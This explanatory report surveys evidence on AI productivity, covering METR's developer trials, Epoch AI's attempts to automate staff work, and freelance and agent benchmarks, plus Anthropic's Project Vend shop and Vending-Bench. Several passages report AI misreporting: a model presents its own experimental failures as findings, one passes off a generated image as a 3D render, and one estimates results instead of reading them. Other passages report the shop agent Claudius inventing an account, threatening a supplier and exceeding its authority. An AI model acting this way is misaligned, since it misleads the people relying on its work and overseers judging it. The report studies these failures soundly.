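A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The programmers expected an *S* of −24%, and after finishing they believed it had been −20%. The measured *S* was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A job that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 48. Economists and machine-learning experts made even less accurate predictions.

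The times included any changes that a colleague asked for in review, so time spent fixing work that passed the tests but fell short of the project's standards counted against the AI. Those standards were very high, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers were also exceptionally hard to help because they had the maintainers' familiarity with the code, which METR's outside contractors had lacked.

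The trial did not isolate missing context as the cause of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five and against six, with the rest unclear. Fewer than half of the programmers had previously used Cursor, the code editor that was the trial's main AI product. It ran Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so the 19% figure is only of historical interest.

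The programmers' mistaken belief matters more today because many claims about AI and productivity, including Sumner's about Bun, rest on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. An error as large as the one in the trial is far too small to explain the difference between a year and 11 days, but it could easily lead someone to mistake a modest slowdown for a modest gain.

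### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned readers not to trust them. AI reduced task time for the original programmers by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

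By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

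An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs. Five take two hours each with or without AI. The other five, like the ones the earlier programmer avoided, take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. All ten would take 110 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 82%. If the programmer submits only the first five, the trial will measure no time saved.

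Most of the programmers and jobs were not affected in this way, so the real distortion is surely smaller, but it probably still hides some of the benefit. One participant also finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI, and others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a job had taken. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data suggest that newer models do speed programmers up materially. That is probably right, but the trial gives little idea of how large the speedup is.

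In November, METR gave every participant the same job, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Because everyone had an AI model and the same job, METR didn't have to persuade anyone to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back the jobs that suited AI best. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

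METR published this pilot as a research note, with less review than its full studies. It compares two AI models, so it doesn't estimate the benefit over working without AI. The fixed job also removed two features that made the original trial interesting. Participants no longer worked in projects they had known for years, and they could time the script to check whether it had become faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier pace has a similar limitation. Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence for it comes from tasks with clear answers.

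### Is the difference length, or vagueness?

These results suggest that length is not the main obstacle. Agents converted Bun, a job that Sumner estimated would have taken three engineers a year. Yet AI slowed people down on two-hour jobs, and maintainers rejected patches for problems whose human solutions averaged 17 lines. In both kinds of short job, the finished work had to satisfy a person with high standards.

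Much of this contrast, however, comes from when the work was done. Sumner used Fable 5 in May 2026, about a year after the first trial ended. In between, METR's longest time horizon rose from about two hours to more than its tasks could reliably measure. A current model might well speed up the same 16 programmers. The studies also measure different things. The trials timed people, whereas the rewrites show that a team ended up with a program it was willing to use, and teams are unlikely to publicize rewrites they abandon. MirrorCode helps correct for this selective reporting because Epoch reported the failures as well.

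The patch study avoids most of these problems because it compared scores for the same patches from the same models. The scores fell when people judged the patches instead of automatic tests. This is good evidence that the tests overstated how useful those models' work would be, but it doesn't measure the gap for Fable 5.2. Measuring that would require giving one current model tasks with and without a full specification in the same project, and having the same maintainers judge the results.

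Bun would be a good place to try it. Sumner made the port manageable partly by postponing questions of taste, and the new code still looks much like Zig. About 4% of it is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its usual protections. The team plans to reduce that share and make the code more natural to a Rust programmer. The million checks will still catch most changes that break something, but they don't measure whether the code has become easier to work with, and Bun's maintainers may disagree with each other about that.

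## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work

Epoch AI publishes articles, charts and data tools. Its staff have to decide when each one is ready to publish, because there is no automatic test for this. During 2026, Epoch gave some of its staff's work to AI models and held the results to the standard it expects of its employees.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports what happened when the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks that Epoch's staff had already done, and gives his forecasts of when an AI would succeed. He chose tasks, most of them his own, that mattered to his job and would be fairly hard for the models of the time. In February, he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. A task counted as done only if he would use the result.

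| Task | Result in February | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web tool | A working site with wrong predictions | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

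The web tool lets visitors experiment with GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters. Claude Code, the agent recreating the tool, had a fairly complete specification because it could consult the academic paper and the original site. Its version looked good, but many of the predictions were far from the real model's. For example, predicted economic growth started at 5–6%, fell to 3% as automation increased, and rose again near full automation.

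For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article that Ho had already published, on how well forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. It had the survey results to work from and several earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims that Ho could not find any justification for. He sent it about forty comments in two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather start from scratch.

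Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying. Claude's browser extension could not copy all the text out of Google Docs. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the web tool, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write one. He argued that companies have more to gain from automating programming and find it hard to measure whether a model's writing has improved. His forecast for the web tool relied partly on METR's time horizons, which he assumed would double about twice a year. They have grown faster since then, so his forecast may be too cautious. Agents have also become better at using a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six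 months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, though playing a game is very different from handling footnotes in Substack.

Ho did not expect to lose his job as soon as an AI could do all three tasks. If a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the hard part of making a podcast would then be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

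### Eleven tasks with a new employee's context

In October, Epoch published a larger version of the test, called the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes it as a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects.

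Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, whereas Opus 4.5 had benefited from comments in Ho's trial.

Epoch scored the work by hand against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good result. A rubric for the customer report might require it to count each chain of shops once and state which years it covers. A model's score is the share of the criteria that its work met, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Scoring by hand takes much more effort than running automatic tests. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Evaluations* asked for someone to choose the tasks, write the rubrics and assess each new model in words as well as numbers.

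Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. The leading models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples, design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

### Why 65% is a fail

If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier criteria. For instance, they can suggest promising research directions but are worse at turning one into an experiment that someone could run.

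A model can meet most of the criteria and still pass almost no tasks. Suppose, for example, that each task has 15 criteria and that the model's chance of meeting one doesn't depend on whether it meets the others.

| Share of criteria met | Chance of meeting all 15 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% |
| 82% | 5% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |

The step from 65% to 82% barely changes how much work Epoch could hand over, but the smaller step from 82% to 95% changes it a lot. Real criteria are not independent, and the last few are probably the hardest, so progress could stall just before models meet all of them. Still, the example supports Hong and colleagues' explanation of why AI has had less economic effect than benchmark scores suggest. The savings are limited as long as a person has to find and fix the mistakes, but they could grow quickly once models start to meet every criterion.

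AI work that falls short can still be useful. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites Epoch AI's polling, which shows that people who use AI in their jobs mostly use it for part of a task. Whether a flawed draft saves time depends on how long it takes to correct, and Ho's forty comments on one article were too much correction for the draft to be worthwhile.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the models' failure on every remaining task partly a result of the test's design. If Epoch had kept the chart task and scored it at 100%, the leading models' average would have been only about 68%, but Epoch would have reported that AI could do one of its 12 tasks.

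### A faulty experiment and a crowded chart

One October task involved running a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra had to set a token budget, which limits how much text the tested models can produce per run. It set the budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

If a model is right in 80% of the runs it finishes, but 22% of its runs end early and count as wrong, its score drops to about 62%, although the model is no worse. A model that reasons at length before answering would lose more than one that answers immediately, so the experiment could rank the two in the wrong order.

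Astra's own results contained evidence of the fault, since more than a fifth of the runs came back empty. A careful researcher would have opened a few of them, raised the budget and started again. A busy reader of Astra's report might have believed the finding, which makes this kind of error more harmful than a crash. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also found misleading write-ups when they tested AI models on AI research.

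In a graphic design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style. The model produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The model can usually make an acceptable basic chart, but that probably leaves little to decide once the data are chosen, whereas a designer has to decide what to leave out.

When METR's staff rated evaluations designed by AI, it was hard to tell whether the models lacked context or judgement. Missing context is a poor explanation for Astra's mistake, because investigating an empty result requires no knowledge of Epoch. It may partly explain Fable's mistake, since the designer knows Epoch's readers, but someone without that knowledge could also have seen that the graph was too crowded. These are only two cases, and Epoch chose them because they illustrate the problem well.

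### Two models that tie on benchmarks

In November, Epoch tested six recent models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. The table compares the leading models' scores with their results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

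| Model | Report | Average score on Epoch's work | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

The two newest models share the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's work. October's results showed a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the index implies a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, yet the two models tied when Epoch's staff graded their work.

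Some of the 17-point difference could be luck. If a model's score on a task typically varied by 15 points between attempts, the average scores of two equally good models that attempted each of 11 tasks once would typically differ by about 6 points (15 × √2 / √11). A 17-point difference would then be unusual, though different tasks might have produced a smaller one.

A more likely cause is that GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually bad at working out what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to understand what the user meant. Those strengths would help on benchmarks with clear answers or AI graders, and much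 less with Epoch's staff. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on other users' complaints, but it fits the scores.

If the two rounds were equally difficult, Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next and Astra gained none. So models can improve quickly at this kind of work, but they can also score higher on benchmarks without getting better at it.

The November round also had a partial success, in which two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. That is below the standard for employees, but organisations pay contractors for such work, so a model at this level could already replace some paid labour.

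On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may partly explain why they relied on first attempts, since an agent that rates its draft above a better human version has little reason to revise it. If so, telling the agent to check its work would do little good. Replacing Epoch's human graders with a model would also be risky, because the model might give high marks to work with the faults the staff object to.

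### Beyond one small organisation

Epoch is small, and 11 tasks cannot represent all of its own work, let alone a hospital's or a law firm's. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* supports Epoch's finding that models rarely produce finished professional work. Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of the freelance projects in that paper to a standard that a client would accept.

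Epoch's graders know their house style very well, so they can spot faults that an outsider would miss, but they may also reject charts that another organisation would publish. They were also assessing possible replacements for themselves. Their willingness to automate the basic charts suggests that this did not lead them to reject good work, but it does not prove that they were impartial.

A score of 100% is also a demanding standard for comparison. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his own drafts, so an employee's first version might not meet every criterion either. The maintainers in METR's patch study also rejected some human-written code that their projects had previously accepted. If new employees averaged 90% on their first attempts at Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2's score of 82% would be much closer to human performance. Having graders score some human first drafts, without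 telling them who wrote each one, would show how large the difference is.

The biggest omission is learning on the job. A new designer whose first chart was too crowded would get feedback, and their tenth chart would probably be better. Epoch's models had about the same context as a new employee but only one attempt, so their scores reflect something like performance on the first day at work. Agents can now keep notes between sessions, and forty comments on one article might mean thirty fewer are needed on the next. Ho's trial offers only a little evidence on this, because he gave feedback to one model on one article.

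## Freelance projects and professional assignments

Epoch's 11 tasks came from one small organisation. Three larger tests draw on dozens of occupations, and the same models score very differently on them. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a human expert on 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but less than half as high on the Remote Labor Index.

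### Matching an expert's document

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the benchmark has 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average.

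Each GDPval task has a written brief and, where necessary, reference files. The model gets one attempt and usually produces a document or a spreadsheet. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a potential client. The model receives the client's request and a price list, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. If "Write a report on our customers" were a GDPval task, the brief would specify the report's audience and the years to cover, and the sales data would be included.

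Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026). A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results, just under 50% (Barlow, *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

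Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the models' scores. If two equally good experts competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. But GPT-5.2 Pro won more than twice as often as it lost, so the graders clearly preferred its work. Their reasons are less clear. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI gets graders to think like paying customers instead of judging by appearance. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier with time. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write with hindsight.

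Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* covers newer models but ranks them against each other rather than against people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are nearly tied, since a ten-point lead on the usual Elo scale gives a model only a 51% chance of winning a comparison.

### Satisfying a paying client

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that people had already completed for money. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Many involve 3D models, architecture, video or graphic design. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and the average price was $633.

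Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's work. The submission passes if most of them think it is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Unlike Epoch, the researchers decided against rubrics, because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, which is less impressive given that almost everything failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of submissions would agree just as often.

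Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects. These six projects were worth $1,720 in total, so they were smaller than average. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators described in about 400 assessments. Some submissions had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 46% | Child-like drawings made from basic shapes |
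| Incomplete work | 36% | A video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 18% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 15% | A house that looks different in each view |

The best score has since risen to 15.8%, achieved by Fable 5. Clark (2026) reported it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* when the result came out in July. On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, Opus 4.8 is second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 is third with 6.3%. The leaderboard does not include Fable 5's successors or any version of GPT-6, so the best current agents may well do better.

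Some of the improvement came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

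Better conditions can't explain the whole increase. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents but scored only about 4%. Opus 4.8 worked in nearly the same conditions as Fable 5, though with a smaller budget, and completed about half as many projects.

### Reproducing a result that a program can check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns real projects into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to radiology. More than 250 experts contributed the projects, which had taken them days or weeks. Code grades 93% of the task types. An AI model grades the rest by answering narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a screenshot shows the right map.

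In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise it is:

score = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

Here *a* is the share of the finished surface within 0.3 millimetres of the expert's version, and *b* is the share within 2 millimetres. If *a* is 80% and *b* is 100%, the agent scores 0.86 and fails, because passing requires full marks.

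Grading by code limits which tasks can be used. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is no objective way to check the result. Reproducing a particular existing game is suitable, since a program can compare the maps and characters. A customer report would qualify if the agent had to match a known set of figures, but not if it had to decide which figures the company needed.

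The table shows the share of tasks that agents passed at launch in June 2026.

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Fable 5 in Claude Code | Best result by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23% | 21% | 24% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| All | 152 | 24% | 22% | 24% |

The 2.6% represents a single task. Sun and colleagues describe the easiest group as work that agents could already partly do and the hardest as work on which most agents scored zero. The large differences between groups are therefore partly due to how the groups were defined.

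Agents have improved quickly since then. On 147 tasks from the first version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard gives Claude Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 38.2%. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9% and Opus 5.5 at 43.4%. Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on the new set with the same scaffold, which suggests that the new tasks are slightly easier. The rise from 24% to 38% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the rise to 46%. The new leaderboard doesn't separate results by difficulty, so it doesn't show how many of the hardest tasks agents can now do.

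### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | Complete brief, with reference files if needed | Client's brief and input files, checked for gaps | Full instructions, input files and the software to use |
| Time for a person | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Days or weeks |
| Grader | Experts who don't know which work is AI's | Three trained evaluators | Mostly code |
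| Pass standard | At least as good as an expert's work | At least as good as a professional's, and acceptable to a client | Full marks |
| First best score | Just under 50% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24% (June 2026) |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 45.9% (version 1.1) |

GDPval and the freelance projects both provide everything the worker needs, so missing information can't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much better on GDPval. The pass standards are also fairly similar, since in both tests people compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. The freelance test further requires that a client would accept the work, which probably lowers scores somewhat.

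Length doesn't explain the difference well either, even though the freelance projects took people four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time, agents were no less successful on the longer ones. It concluded that time horizons, which METR uses for software, don't suit this mixture of work. Current models can take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

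The most likely explanation is that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the freelance projects mostly produce something to look at or listen to. This could also explain why GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but not on the freelance projects. Code can check measurements and file contents, but people also notice whether an animation looks amateurish. Fable 5's larger budget may also have helped it.

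### Failures from missing context

Few failures in these three tests come from missing context, because the researchers filled most of the gaps. Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for missing materials and clarifications. Reviewers of Agents' Last Exam checked that each task gave enough information to reach the correct result. The freelance test also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues.

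Scores on these tests are therefore not evidence of how well agents handle vague requests. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context raised their GDPval scores, so an office that provides less context should expect worse results. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mainly lead people to delegate more and spend more time checking, without automating whole jobs.

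APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, recreates some of the mess of real work by including folders full of irrelevant files with its banking, consulting and legal tasks. In February the best model completed 30% of the tasks, though they take experts only about two hours. Version 1.1 puts some of the necessary details in messages and files that the agent has to search. Mercor (2026) found that a model might work out the details from the messages in one attempt and not look for them at all in the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts. Claude models searched slightly less often but generally made better use of what they found. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, succeeding in all four attempts on 56% of the tasks.

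### Failures from weak tools

Weak tools caused some of the early failures on freelance projects. The agents used the Linux operating system, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to work with less capable programs. Some agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbles on-screen text. Weak tools may also explain the unusable files and the eight-second video.

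Quality is still a problem even with better software. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a rough, untextured 3D model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator and falsely presented it as a render of that model. Weak 3D skills explain the rough model, but not the false presentation. A client who opened only the picture might have accepted it.

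About a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam call for graphical software, but agents often wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues had AI models classify Claude Opus 4.7's failures, except those where it ran out of time.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Lack of specialised knowledge | 25% |
| Gave up early or left out required files | 17% |
| Wrong format or location | 10% |
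| Faulty code or calculation | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble operating graphical software | 4% |

Sun and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the main obstacle is lack of knowledge of the field. The largest category of mistakes, wrong strategy, is supposed to exclude those caused by ignorance of the field. The researchers also told the model that classified the mistakes to choose lack of knowledge whenever an expert would have avoided one, and an expert would have avoided most of them.

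Two of Opus 4.7's attempts look more like carelessness. Both tasks had clear instructions. In one, a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould, it set up the software properly and ran the simulation, but then estimated some of the results instead of taking them from the output. In the other, it had to choose the better of two annotations on each of nine chest X-rays, but it examined only a few of the images closely and used rules of thumb for the rest.

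### Failures from the pass standard

Changing only the grader can make a large difference. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the score from human graders. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch something like the fake bathroom picture, and AI judges have trouble using the same software as the agents they grade. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

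Partial credit makes a similar difference. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77% of the available marks on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 but passed only 46% of the tasks. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 33%, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published results in September. The test has about 13 criteria per document, so if the criteria were independent, a model could score 33% by meeting 92% of them.

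On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of tax work, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% on the rubric. The pass rate is low partly because of this high threshold and partly because the agents have to search client records for issues the client may have overlooked.

A strict standard is reasonable when one fault makes the work useless, for example if a cutting tool would hit the machine. It is harder to defend in a music task from Agents' Last Exam, where the agent had to turn a recording into an orchestral score. Opus 4.7 exported a music file but apparently not the printable score or a screenshot of the notation software, so it received zero before anyone checked the notes. An orchestra would need the printed score to play the piece, but not the screenshot.

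## Leaving an agent in charge of a shop, a business or a workday

An agent that runs a shop gets only a goal, such as making a profit, rather than the brief a freelancer gets, so it has to work out every day what needs doing. It must also keep its own records, because months of messages won't fit in its context window. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, have put agents in charge of both real and simulated shops.

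### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

In spring 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, now a very old model, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius in *Project Vend*, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, talk to customers on Slack, change prices and write notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesalers.

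Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for one. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It missed a chance to make a profit when someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

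Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end its discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius began emailing Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after Claudius recorded a meeting with security in its notes and wrote that someone had modified it to believe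 it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described in December, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Losing weeks became rare and the business expanded to New York and London, but it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

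Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also made it check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic, and Anthropic considers this check one of the most effective changes. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic changed the model, instructions and tools together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Employees had also grown tired of haggling, which would have helped profits even without the other changes.

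Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. One of its messages misstated the amount left to reach a $15,000 sales target by $64. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was separate from Claudius's.

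Employees found new ways to get the agents into trouble. One proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

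*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had published a third experiment with real money and goods, this time a marketplace. Andon Labs has had agents called Luna and Mona manage physical retail businesses. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on a publicity event it held. The sales figure does not show whether the business makes a profit.

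### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, before the office shop opened. The Decoder reports that every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. In one run, a Claude agent wrongly decided that it had to close the business, tried to contact a nonexistent FBI office and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly wild legal threats.

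Those models are long out of date, and newer ones take a harder version of the test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

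Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances at the end of the year, here rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Results vary a lot between runs of the same model. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists a spread of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5, so its $245 lead over the older Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that it is better. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and got low prices by bargaining or finding other suppliers.

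According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, a figure based on a calculation rather than on a person playing the game. Even the best score is only about a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. This linear trend is much less dramatic than the exponential growth in time horizons for software, though it may not continue.

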